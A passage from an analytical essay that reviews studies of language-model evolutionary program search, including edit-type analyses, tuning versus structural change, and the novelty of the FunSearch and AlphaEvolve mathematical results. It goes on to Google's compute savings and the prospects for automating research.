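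But they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and single runs can be misleading. In the earlier paper *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks. On a task about sending data between cloud computing centres, the system that did worst in a typical run did best when they compared each system's best result from 40 runs. So the tallies of wins and losses on the nine mathematical problems could change if someone repeated the experiment.

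Some of the problems also leave little room for one method to beat another. All methods tied on the uncertainty inequality, which has three adjustable numbers, and on the spacing of 16 points, so those results can't be used to tell whether the evolutionary loop helps. The methods differ much more on the Heilbronn and kissing problems, which leave more room for improvement.

These objections weaken the case against large archives more than the case for revising programs. Revision beat independent sampling in most of the comparisons, with both old and new models, and its advantage was greatest on tasks where good solutions take many successive improvements. No equal-cost comparison has yet shown that an archive adds much to revising the best program, but nobody has made one at the scale of the searches that set records. The loop therefore does add something to repeated sampling, mainly by giving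 the model a better program to start from, though on many tasks a capable model needs little of that help.

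## Do the edits contain new ideas or adjustments of known ones?

Comparisons of evolution with sampling rely on final scores, which do not show what the model changed along the way. Two searches can reach the same score even if one switched to a better method and the other found better settings for its original method. This difference matters if most of the loop's benefit comes from revising a good program.

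Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, write a program as p = s(θ), where s is the structure, or the steps the program carries out, and θ is the list of constants in those steps. Suppose a circle-packing program places 26 circles on a grid and then shifts them by random steps of at most 0.1, keeping each shift that makes room for larger circles. Changing 0.1 to 0.05 alters only θ. Replacing the random shifts with a solver that adjusts all the centres and radii together alters s and introduces new constants, such as the solver's tolerance.

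Neither edit has to contain a new idea. The solver would be new to this program, but textbooks have described it for decades. Adding a known method to a program that lacked it is recombination. This differs from tuning, which changes only the numbers, and from writing a structure that nobody had written before.

### Nine types of edit in 121 runs

Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each, which produced more than 10,000 programs. They used five language models and four open frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, in which the model writes down lessons from earlier attempts. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical problems, such as circle packing, and ten were programming contests. The researchers read samples of edits, each the difference between a program and its parent, until they found no new types. A language model then gave every edit at least one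 of nine labels, and about two thirds received more than one.

| Type of edit | What changes | Example from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Constants only | A new cooling rate for an optimizer |
| Local refinement | Part of an existing routine | A bonus for positions at the boundary |
| Architecture | A core part gives way to a different approach | A formula instead of testing many sizes |
| Composition | A new component joins the existing ones | An extra kind of move that swaps items |
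| Efficiency | The same result takes less computation | A partial sort instead of a full one |
| Bug fix | A hidden error disappears | A check for a failed subroutine |
| Pruning | A phase or feature disappears | No final round of random shaking |
| Refactoring | The layout of the code, not its behaviour | A definition moves to an earlier place |
| External dependency | The program gains or loses a library | A switch to the JAX library |

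Tuning was the most common type of edit, but three rarer types were more likely to raise the score above the parent's. The odds of a gain were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed a library as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for efficiency changes and 1.55 times as high for architecture changes. For example, if other edits raised the score 20% of the time, architecture changes would raise it 28% of the time and library changes 47%.

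The figure for libraries is the least reliable of the three. It comes from only 104 edits, and this was the only edit type on which the labelling model failed a check against a person's labels, though the two agreed well overall. Such an edit can also gain a lot without much ingenuity. In the study's example, the parent program contained only a placeholder comment, which the edit replaced with a complete optimizer that uses JAX, a library that computes derivatives automatically.

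An edit can also improve on its parent without contributing to the final result, because a weak program is easy to improve. Among the edits that set a new best score for their run, efficiency changes were 1.49 times as common as among all edits, and tuning was 1.32 times as common. Tuning was also overrepresented on the path from the starting program to the final one. That path had a median of only six edits on the mathematical problems and four on the contests, so most of the 100 iterations produced programs that were not ancestors of the final one.

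How often a model changes a program's structure also depends on the program it is given to start from. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch to look for lists of items on which a simple rule for packing bins does badly. When they started from a list of fixed numbers, the search tried other numbers instead of adding loops or formulas. Starting from a short loop that generated the items gave a low first score but better final results than starting from the fixed list.

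Some of the tuning in these runs may also come from the format in which the model has to write its changes. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that 20% of changed lines brought back a deleted line with different numbers when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote edits to a program. The share was 2% when the same model wrote out the whole program each time.

### Repeated lines and repeated prompts

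Pelleriti and colleagues read the edits and noticed that models often put back code that an earlier edit had removed. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines repeated a line deleted earlier in the same ancestry, usually about five iterations before. In one run on the Heilbronn triangle problem, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Later edits restored the old value, removed it again and restored it once more, all within 14 iterations.

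The paper's main text describes the repeated lines as exact copies, but according to its appendix, the 30% also includes lines that match a deleted one except for their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing, so the share of exact copies is presumably lower. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but one would expect some increase in any long search because deleted lines accumulate. Restoring a line can also be sensible if its replacement did worse. A programmer who had already tried 0.99992 twice would probably remember it, but the model has only the information the loop puts in the prompt. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier edits deleted.

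Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether a breakthrough would happen again under the same conditions. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, they sent the original prompt to a model ten more times. The replies almost always ran, but they were almost never the same program, and they reached a median of 76% of the original score. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible.

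The 76% does not quite support this, because it is a share of the total score, not of the gain. If the parent scored 90% as high as the new program, a reply at 76% would be worse than the parent. In one case, on an autocorrelation problem, the replies reached 96% of the original score, but the researchers classed them as a return to the parent. The experiment does show that the same prompt can lead to many different working programs. A breakthrough is often one of the luckier ones, which helps explain why single runs of these systems vary so much.

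### Tuning a program from the middle of a run

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of a run's progress could come from tuning alone. They took programs from the middle of runs and kept their structure fixed. A language model chose up to eight constants in each program, such as step sizes and numbers of restarts, and proposed a range for each. Bayesian optimization then looked for better values. This method fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings tested so far, and uses it to choose the next setting to test. Each program got 24 tests, the first eight with random settings.

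Tuning raised the scores of 22 of the 36 programs. For 13 of the 15 programs where the comparison was made, the tuned version matched or beat the best program from the entire run. In one run on the Heilbronn triangle problem, evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an earlier program from the same run gave 0.886.

One reading is that late evolution is mostly inefficient tuning. The language model has to write an edit to try a new constant, often without a record of which values have failed, while a classical tuner records every value it tries and uses the full record to choose the next. This fits the earlier finding that classical tuners beat language-model agents when both could change only a fixed list of settings.

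But the tuner could not have supplied the structure. By the middle of a run, the search had already settled on a method, and a language model also chose which constants to tune and over what range. On this reading, the model does the harder part early, and later iterations waste it on work that suits a simpler tool. The edits also kept adding constants to tune. On the mathematical problems, the best program typically grew a third longer during a run, while its number of constants grew by 70%.

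The two readings are compatible because they describe different stages of a run. To weigh them, researchers would have to tune the starting programs too. If a tuned starting program reached the final program's score, the structural edits would have added little. The published comparison covers only programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems. It also compares a tuned program with an untuned final one, which might have improved with tuning as well.

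### What separates good optimizers from poor ones

If most edits are small adjustments, a model that adjusts programs reliably should do well even without original ideas. For *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks and collected 72,000 candidates. The candidates included routes through 30 or 60 cities, prompts for another model, equations that fit data and bin-packing programs, so the study covers more than code.

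A model's performance without evolution only partly predicted its final result. On the 60-city problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B started at a similar level. Gemini's routes kept improving and became more alike, while Mistral kept producing very different routes with little improvement. Across the study, the novelty of a model's candidates, measured by their distance from the nearest earlier candidate, did not predict success. The most successful models were those whose candidates most often beat their parents, usually by a small margin.

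This result is partly circular, because a search that improves more often usually ends higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a more convincing test, pairing models with similar first attempts but different rates of improvement. On the route and bin-packing tasks, results got steadily worse as the weaker improver produced more of the candidates. The effect was smaller and less consistent for prompts. They acknowledge that the paired models may have differed in other ways. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

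More novel candidates made a new best score more likely when the candidates in a generation were close to one another, but novelty brought little benefit when they were widely scattered. An unusual change to a promising program was therefore more useful than a completely different program.

A search can also benefit from learning what to leave out. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, had a language model list the concepts in each program and arrange them in a tree from general to specific. For a program with the set of concepts b, their method estimates

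w(b) = P(b | high score) / P(b | low score),

and it prefers to revise programs for which w is large. A concept that is three times as common among high-scoring programs as among low-scoring ones raises w, and a concept that appears mostly in failures lowers it.

The researchers tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on several combinatorial problems, including circle packing, in 60 runs of only 25 iterations per problem. On average, the method did better than choosing programs by score. It identified similar useful concepts in the better and worse halves of the runs, but in the better half it learned much more about which concepts to avoid. The method mainly prevented very poor runs and did less to improve the best ones.

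Leleu and colleagues suggest that the model has tendencies from its training that don't suit the task and that the search has to suppress. The comparison between runs shows only a correlation, but the method recovered the value of each concept well in a simulation where the researchers had set those values. If their explanation is right, the model's prior contains misleading regularities along with useful ones, and one function of the evaluator is to expose the misleading ones.

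### Hypotheses, predictions and a minimal loop

Human researchers often choose a change because they have a hypothesis about why it should work. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to do the same while writing a program to find short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. In each iteration, the agent stated a hypothesis, predicted a range for the score, changed the program and explained any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a different way of looking at the problem.

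The resulting program, DALE, beat the standard tool STREME on data for 132 proteins, with an average score of 0.842 against 0.803. The score is the probability that a discovered pattern ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy. DALE also ran 11 times as fast. The agent seemed to have made a discovery by the scientific method, so Smith tested whether the method was responsible for it.

This was a preregistered ablation with ten versions of the agent, ten runs per version and 15 scored iterations per run, all using GLM-4.7. The minimal version gave the model only the problem, the evaluator's interface, a starting program and its last attempt. For comparison, Smith calculated the expected best of 15 independent attempts by fresh agents. The last column of the table gives the best score any program of each kind reached on separate data for 53 proteins.

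| Method | Average score used in the search | Tokens per run | Best score on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 111 million | 0.877 |
| Independent attempts | 0.846 | about 15 million | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 7 million | 0.874 |

The full procedure did worse than independent attempts and used more than seven times as many tokens. Smith attributes the high token use mainly to the agent rereading its own notes. The minimal loop did best on the score the search optimized, but its lead disappeared on separate data. Optimizing that score too hard could even make results on separate data worse. In one run of another version, the score on separate data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score used in the search kept rising.

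Accurate prediction is one sign of understanding, and the agent's predictions were also poor. Depending on the version, 32% to 61% of results fell inside the predicted range, and most of the others fell below it. Accuracy did not improve during a run, and removing the predictions did not lower the scores.

Smith concludes that the agents were reusing what the model had learned in training, and that automated research of this kind is "sampling, selection, and remixing". DALE fits this description because it counts short DNA words and refines the promising ones with a statistical method that motif-finding tools have used since the 1990s. But according to Smith, no existing tool chooses its starting words the way DALE does, by combining two criteria.

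This conclusion goes further than an experiment with one model and one task can support. Smith never made independent attempts with the minimal loop's short prompt, so the loop's lead over sampling may come partly from the prompt. The highest score on the separate data, 0.882, came from an evolutionary run with CodeEvolve, though two repeats of that run scored only 0.805 and 0.702. The experiment is good evidence that writing out hypotheses did not help this agent, but a stronger model might make better use of them.

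### Adding ideas from published research

A search that mostly recombines ideas the model has learned should stall when the model does not propose the right ones. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, in which the task was to predict the side effects of drugs from their molecular structure. After 100 iterations, an open AlphaEvolve-style search had raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797. The best program was one edit away from the starting program, and later refinements of it did not improve the score.

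The researchers then used their own system, DeepEvolve, in which one model searches the literature and writes a proposal, and another then edits the code. Its best program came from the fifth generation and reached 0.815. Its additions included contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize two altered versions of the same molecule as related. Another addition was to hide characteristic groups of atoms and have the network reconstruct them.

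In circle packing, by contrast, evolution without literature research achieved about 90% of DeepEvolve's gain, probably because a general model already knows the standard methods for this kind of problem. The score was the average total radius for packings of 26 to 32 circles. It started at 0.389, because the first program suited only 26 circles and often produced invalid packings for other numbers. Evolution alone raised it to 2.735, and DeepEvolve raised it to 2.981.

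DeepEvolve made additional model calls, so the comparison is not at equal compute, and it used models from early 2025. A current model might propose contrastive learning without looking it up. Still, the molecular task suggests that a shortage of ideas can limit a search even when the loop works properly. The new ideas in DeepEvolve's program came from published work, so it was also recombining known ideas, but with more of them to draw on.

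### Recombination, tuning and new structure

For searches of about a hundred iterations, the evidence suggests roughly that tuning is the most frequent kind of change, while the larger improvements come from changes of structure. On mathematical problems, a short run of a standard tuner can often produce the gains that the search makes late. The structural changes that the studies describe in detail are mostly known methods in a new combination, such as a gradient-based optimizer for an autocorrelation problem or contrastive learning for molecules. The studies show little sign of methods without clear precedents, but they were not designed to find such methods. None of them measures exactly how much each type of change contributes, and counting edits would not show this because most edits mix several types.

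The edit labels describe how a program differs from its parent, not from the literature. A textbook algorithm and one that nobody had written before would both count as changes of architecture. The concept trees have a similar weakness, because the model that names the concepts will tend to describe an unfamiliar idea in familiar terms.

Structure and numbers are also harder to separate than the formula p = s(θ) implies. Setting a weight to zero can switch off part of a program, and a list of circle centres largely determines a packing. A search could therefore find a new packing by changing only constants, and the edit would still count as tuning.

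Very few of FunSearch's experiments reached its record cap set, and an average over all their edits would have hidden the few edits that led to it. To find those edits, someone would have to trace the record program's ancestry and compare each step with earlier mathematics.

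## Are the discovered programs new, and who understands them?

Researchers can compare a program's result with what people already knew, even without the program's full ancestry. How much of a discovery the result is depends on whether the model had seen it in training, whether the program shows why it holds, and who learns something from it that they can build on. The same result can count as a discovery by one of these criteria but not by another.

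### Whether the model had already seen the answer

A language model's training data, drawn from public text and code, may include the solution to a known problem, so a search that only matches the best known result is weak evidence of discovery. If the search beats that result, the model cannot have copied the answer unless specialists had overlooked a publication containing it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues make this argument for FunSearch, and it is close to conclusive about the results themselves.

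In less famous experiments, FunSearch looked for codes for a noisy channel whose symbols form a cycle, where the receiver may confuse each symbol with its two neighbours. The goal is to find as many words of a given length as possible that the receiver can never confuse with one another. With seven symbols and words of length five, FunSearch found 367 words, matching the best known result. With eleven symbols and words of length four, it found 754, beating the previous record of 748. Only the new record rules out memorization by itself, but the program behind the 367-word result is probably not a copy either, because it builds the words directly, whereas the published method starts from a related problem and adapts the solution.

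Training dates are another kind of evidence, since a model cannot have learned a result that appeared after its training ended. This evidence weakens over time, as newer models are trained on more recent results. Finding 512 points in eight dimensions was a discovery in 2023, but a model that does it today may have learned it in training. Ellenberg and colleagues expect this problem to become general when researchers test language models on mathematics.

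Neither a beaten record nor a training date shows that the techniques are new. FunSearch's programs consist of loops, comparisons and arithmetic that any programmer would recognize. Similarly, a proof can be new even if every step uses a textbook lemma, because nobody had combined those steps before. A program that beats a record can't have been copied, but it may still recombine known techniques, which the studies of individual edits found to be common.

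### Reading the 512-point cap set

FunSearch produced a priority function that builds its 512-point cap set, but no explanation of the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe in their paper's supplement how they worked out what the set was. They first looked at the vectors in the order the program had added them. The first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had four non-zero entries each, and the last 128 had five. A cap set has no inherent order, so a search that returned only the set might have mixed these groups together.

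The set contains exactly half of the 256 vectors of length eight that have no zero. To find out which half, the researchers returned to the code and saw that it compares entries in mirrored positions: the second with the eighth, the third with the seventh, and the fourth with the sixth. Of these vectors, the set contains those in which at least two of the three pairs match. It contains half because four of the eight possible combinations of matches and mismatches meet this condition. With some further conditions, the researchers described the other 384 vectors in the set in similar terms and replaced the program with an explicit construction.

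One part of the construction is easy to explain. Three entries that are each 1 or 2 add up to a multiple of three only if all three are equal, so three different vectors without zeros never form a line. All 256 vectors without zeros would therefore make a valid cap set, the same size as the one from FunSearch's trivial starting function. The record set contains only half of them, selected by the mirror rule, plus 384 vectors that contain zeros. The construction does not show why so many vectors can be added to this half without forming a line, and a computer has to check that no three of the 512 vectors form one.

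The researchers also noticed a strong resemblance to the Hill cap, a set of 112 points from 1973 that is the largest possible in six dimensions. It contains 32 vectors without zeros, chosen by a similar mirror rule, and 80 vectors with three non-zero entries. The model's training data may well have included descriptions of the Hill cap. But the researchers had to write the code for the mirrored version themselves from descriptions in the literature, so the model probably had no such code to copy.

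### The symmetry in the program for I(12, 7)

The researchers learned more from the program for the admissible set I(12, 7), which has 792 vectors. It loops over the 12 coordinates, but it uses only the remainder when a coordinate's number is divided by four, and it compares an entry only with entries four or eight places away. This divides the coordinates into four groups of three. Rotating the three entries within a group doesn't change a vector's priority.

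To see the pattern more clearly, the researchers ran FunSearch again from this program with a different score,

s = |A| − 10⁻⁶ · m,

where |A| is the size of the admissible set and m is the number of vectors left out of the set although they had a higher priority than some vector in it. A program with a small m describes the set itself and relies less on the skeleton to strike out invalid vectors. The new program was longer than the old one but made the grouping easier to recognize. FunSearch's preference for short programs often makes them readable, but here the researchers gained clarity by accepting a longer one.

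A symmetric priority function does not guarantee a symmetric set, because the skeleton skips vectors that conflict with earlier ones. The researchers checked the set and found that it had the symmetry too, which was surprising because fewer than 1% of full I(12, 7) sets do. Since 1 and 2 are interchangeable under the rules for admissible sets, swapping all the 1s and 2s in one coordinate gives another admissible set. With 12 coordinates, each set belongs to a family of 2¹² = 4,096. A symmetric set stays symmetric only if, in each group of three coordinates, all three are swapped or none are, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 members of the family, or 0.4%. Yet three of five FunSearch runs found a full set, and all three sets were symmetric.

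The researchers then changed the skeleton so that it considered only symmetric sets. One symbol now stands for three entries and all their rotations, and only seven such symbols can occur in an admissible set. A vector of length 24 becomes a string of eight symbols. There are about 5.8 million such strings, compared with 282 billion vectors, before restricting either count to the required number of non-zero entries. The smaller search space made it feasible to find much larger sets.

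The set I(12, 7) raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The symmetric search then raised it to 2.2194 with I(15, 10), and to 2.2202 with a partial set of 237,984 vectors of length 24. About four fifths of the total gain therefore came after people had read the program and changed the search.

### Who deserves the credit for the symmetry

People could use the symmetry only because FunSearch produced a symmetric program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention two explanations for why it did. Symmetric sets take less code to describe, so a preference for short programs favours them. The model also learned from human code, in which loops that use remainders are common.

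FunSearch's ablations cannot separate the two explanations. The comparison with random edits used the skeleton that already enforced symmetry, so it does not show whether random edits would have found symmetric sets without that constraint. Researchers could settle this by running random edits on the unrestricted I(12, 7) problem and counting how many of the full sets are symmetric. If most were, short programs would explain the preference for symmetry without human coding habits.

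*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising results, including one from Alexander Novikov, who worked on FunSearch. Novikov says that the models of the time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem, and he calls the creativity "a product of hill climbing in the code space". On this account, most of the credit goes to the loop and to the decision to search among programs. But the model determined which steps the climb could take, so the account is compatible with the model having a useful prior for code, though less so with it having any knowledge of cap sets.

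Novikov also says that the team did not know beforehand whether large cap sets had short descriptions. In choosing to search for programs, people guessed that they did, and the guess turned out to be right. The first program was largely due to that guess and to a loop whose model wrote plausible code. The larger sets were mostly due to the people who noticed the program's rotational symmetry and built a new search around it.

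### Programs that work on other sizes

A program that captures why a method works should keep working when the size of the problem changes. FunSearch's programs for packing items into bins as they arrive do this. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve a rule on sets of 120 items, then tested it on sets of up to 1,000. On new sets of 120 items, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for best fit. The difference was larger with 1,000 items, where the evolved rule used 2.47% more than the minimum and best fit used 4.94% more.

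People could also explain why the evolved rule works. It uses the fullest suitable bin only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise chooses one where more space will remain. The smallest item in these tests has size 20, so best fit sometimes leaves a gap of 18 or 19 that no later item can fill. The evolved rule tends to avoid such gaps. Anyone can check this explanation against other item sizes without rerunning the search.

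*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), in which mathematicians used FunSearch to look for special pairs of permutations, reports that programs evolved on fixed instances of a problem generally do not work well on others. But some searches in the same project found, within half an hour, programs whose results grew steadily with the size n, even when the evaluator had tested only one n. A score on a single instance does not distinguish the two kinds of program, so someone has to test them on other instances or read the code.

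### Later cap set bounds

FunSearch's lower bound of 2.2202 is no longer the best, but it was a large step at the time. According to the online table *The cap set constant*, the lower bound had risen by only 0.0007 between 2004 and 2022. The language-model search in *X-evolve* (2025) matched FunSearch's bound and then slightly exceeded it with a partial admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors. By then, the survey *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) had already credited the mathematician Eric Naslund with a higher bound from an unpublished manuscript. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) lists a further improvement by Naslund and proves a much larger one.

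| Lower bound on the capacity | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell, 2022 | Admissible sets from a SAT solver |
| 2.2184 | FunSearch, 2023 | Full set I(12, 7) |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, 2023 | Symmetric partial set, length 24 |
| 2.2203 | *X-evolve*, 2025 | Partial set, length 27 |
| 2.2208 | Naslund, by 2024 | Unpublished manuscript |
| 2.22175 | Naslund, 2026 | Explicit construction |
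| 2.2292 | Lu, 2026 | Recursive construction from parts that contain lines |

Lu's bound exceeds FunSearch's by 0.0090, about four times FunSearch's own improvement on the bound before it. Earlier constructions combined small sets that contained no lines. Lu allows the small sets to contain lines and arranges them so that the combined set has none. Lu changed the method, whereas *X-evolve* found a larger object of the kind FunSearch had already used.

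Lu's construction also depends on FunSearch's result. It starts from the 512-point set, deletes one coordinate from every vector, and picks out the 160 seven-dimensional points that each come from two of the original vectors. Lu uses these to build the two sets of points that the recursion needs. Lu cites the explicit construction of the 512-point set that people had extracted from the program. This use is better evidence of the discovery's value than the record was, because nobody had it in mind when they searched for the set.

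### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions also beat a record. Davis traces the previous record of 592 to a paper by Mikhail Ganzhinov on highly symmetric arrangements of lines. Unlike AlphaEvolve, Ganzhinov apparently found the arrangement by theoretical analysis. The 11-dimensional case takes up one paragraph of the 26-page paper, and the same study of symmetry produced records in 10 and 14 dimensions.

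Mathematicians have proved that no arrangement in 11 dimensions can have more than 868 spheres. The extra sphere closed 0.36% of the gap between the previous best arrangement and that limit. Davis concedes that smaller gains have sometimes excited mathematicians, but finds the earlier work more interesting and more likely to be fruitful, because AlphaEvolve's approach is mathematically more arbitrary.

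The lack of an explanation is a better reason for doubt than the small size of the gain, since the step from 592 to 593 may be hard. Ganzhinov's symmetries gave records in several dimensions, while the 593 spheres are a single case until someone finds a pattern in them. The code may not help much in finding one if it is a numerical optimizer, as in many of AlphaEvolve's geometric searches, because an optimizer's code shows how the computer adjusted the positions but not why the final arrangement exists.

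### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most publicized mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices with 48 scalar multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49.

Davis doubted that the reduction mattered. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. The method therefore needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 are complex. Other researchers have since found schemes that use 48 multiplications without complex numbers, so this objection now applies only to AlphaEvolve's scheme.

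Davis's second objection still holds. The theoretical value of such a scheme lies in using it recursively, by dividing a large matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, each block into a smaller grid, and so on. Each level makes the matrix four times as wide and multiplies the number of multiplications by 48. A matrix of width n = 4ᵏ therefore needs

48ᵏ = n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.792

multiplications, compared with about n^2.807 for Strassen's method. When AlphaEvolve appeared, mathematicians already knew methods with an exponent of about 2.37, although these are too cumbersome for practical use. The 48-multiplication scheme was a new object that left the best exponent where it was.

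### The proof that the exponent is 9/4

The exponent has since been settled. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in early October 2026, and a proof on 24 November that no method can have a lower exponent. To reach that exponent by recursion, a 4-by-4 scheme would need about 23 multiplications instead of 48.

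This should not be counted as a success for evolutionary program search. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the October result to an unnamed internal model, and the published accounts do not describe how the model worked. A search that scores multiplication schemes could not have produced the November lower bound, because better schemes only lower the upper bound on the exponent, while the proof has to cover every possible algorithm. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) called this lower bound the bigger of two shocks, since he had never expected it to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

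The proof assumes that a better algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. Maier explains that such an algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than another part of the proof allows.

People understood the October method quickly. Rafael Pass found an independent proof. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam extended the result to every number system and showed that this kind of argument cannot prove an exponent below 9/4. By the end of October, Shpilka (2026) had written *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, an account for other specialists.

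The November proof has been harder to understand, though not because of doubts about its correctness. OpenAI published it with a version for the proof checker Lean, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed two separate checking programs. But according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), the computer scientist Or Zamir called the 111-page paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said that researchers do not yet understand how the model arrived at one of its main steps.

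That step is important in its own right because it implies that a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, needs more than a fixed number of gates per item to check that all the items in a list are different. Nobody had proved such a bound for a problem of this kind, though researchers had been trying since the early 1970s. The paper used the result to reach 9/4 without pointing out its significance, which Zamir and Ryan Williams recognized when they read the proof after publication.

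## What the results imply for fully automated researchers

Google uses a program that AlphaEvolve found to help run its data centres. It has also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve depends on. Besides improving programs, a fully automated researcher would have to choose problems, form ideas, test them and judge the results, all without people.

What to expect from fully automated researchers depends on which of the three views is right. If the search works because the model carries human insight, informed search could replace a researcher's insight across much of science, since the same models have learned from writing on nearly every subject. If the insight comes from the people who set up the search, automation can go only as far as people supply formulations and scores. If search and understanding differ only by degree, how much can be automated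 varies by task, depending on how much the model's prior shortens the search and how many resources each test takes.

### AlphaEvolve's gains for Google's own computing

The data-centre program is a simple rule that helps Borg, Google's scheduling system, decide which machine should run each job. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which then goes unused. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

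The training gain came from speeding up a kernel, a small routine that runs very often. This kernel multiplies large matrices in pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the pieces. The change made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, up to 32.5% faster. Davis found Google's gains impressive but wrote that the company had given too little information to evaluate them in depth.

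A 1% saving matters more here than in most software, because the faster kernel helps to train the next Gemini model, which AlphaEvolve can then use to look for further savings. Suppose the first round of searches makes training faster by a fraction g, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. While the gains stay small and r is below 1, they add up to about

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r).

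A first gain of 1% leads to a total gain of 2% if r is 0.5, and 10% if r is 0.9. If r is 1, every round adds another 1%, and the speed doubles after about 70 rounds. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The long-run effect therefore depends far more on r than on the size of the first gain.

r cannot be calculated from Google's figures. The easiest improvements tend to come first, which lowers r, but a better model can find improvements that its predecessor missed, which raises it. The 1% saving by itself hardly affects the proposer, because it lowers the cost of training the model without changing the model. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and with AlphaEvolve took days of automated experiments.

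In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. It had also found better rules for choosing which data to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months of human effort. The update lists several uses in science outside mathematics, where Davis had written in 2025 that there was no evidence AlphaEvolve would be useful. These include a 30% reduction in errors in detecting DNA variants, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error. In both cases, people already had something to improve and a way to measure its errors.

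### Which problems in systems research suit the search

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked how much of their own field this kind of search could take over. They study computer systems such as databases and networks, where more than a third of the papers at leading conferences present an algorithm that improves performance. Using mainly OpenEvolve, they matched or beat the best human designs in most of their case studies, usually within hours and for at most tens of dollars.

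One task was to order database transactions, which delay one another when they use the same records. When all the transactions were known in advance and the algorithm was allowed to run slowly, OpenEvolve found an algorithm whose ordering completed them in 34% less time than the best published method's. It puts transactions with few writes first, tries each one in every position and then swaps pairs. These are familiar techniques in a new combination. In a stricter version of the task, the search only rediscovered the published method, which was probably in the model's training data.

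Cheng and colleagues expect the search to work when changes are confined to a small part of the system, the evaluation is reliable, and each test is quick. Protocols that keep many computers in agreement fail the first condition because their parts interact in complex ways. Database queries can fail the second, since no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily rewritten query gives the same answers as the original. Compressing a neural network can fail the third, since one round took more than 12 hours in some cases, and at that rate 100 rounds would take at least 50 days.

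Evolutionary program search can automate designing and evaluating algorithms, but people still have to do the rest of the project. In a survey of 31 PhD students in the field, designing algorithms took 21.5% of their research time and evaluating them took 20.1%. Even if a machine did both instantly, a project would still take 58% as long as before, so a researcher could finish about 1.7 times as many projects. The remaining time goes to choosing and formulating problems, building the evaluation and writing papers. Other AI tools may speed up some of this work.

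This division of labour fits the view that people supply the insight, but Cheng and colleagues also found that human guidance can make a search's results worse. Hints about grouping transactions into batches led to worse designs, and a search without them found a rule that was 30% faster. In a cloud-scheduling problem, starting from a strong human design gave worse results than starting from a simple one.

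### Automated research on measurable alignment failures

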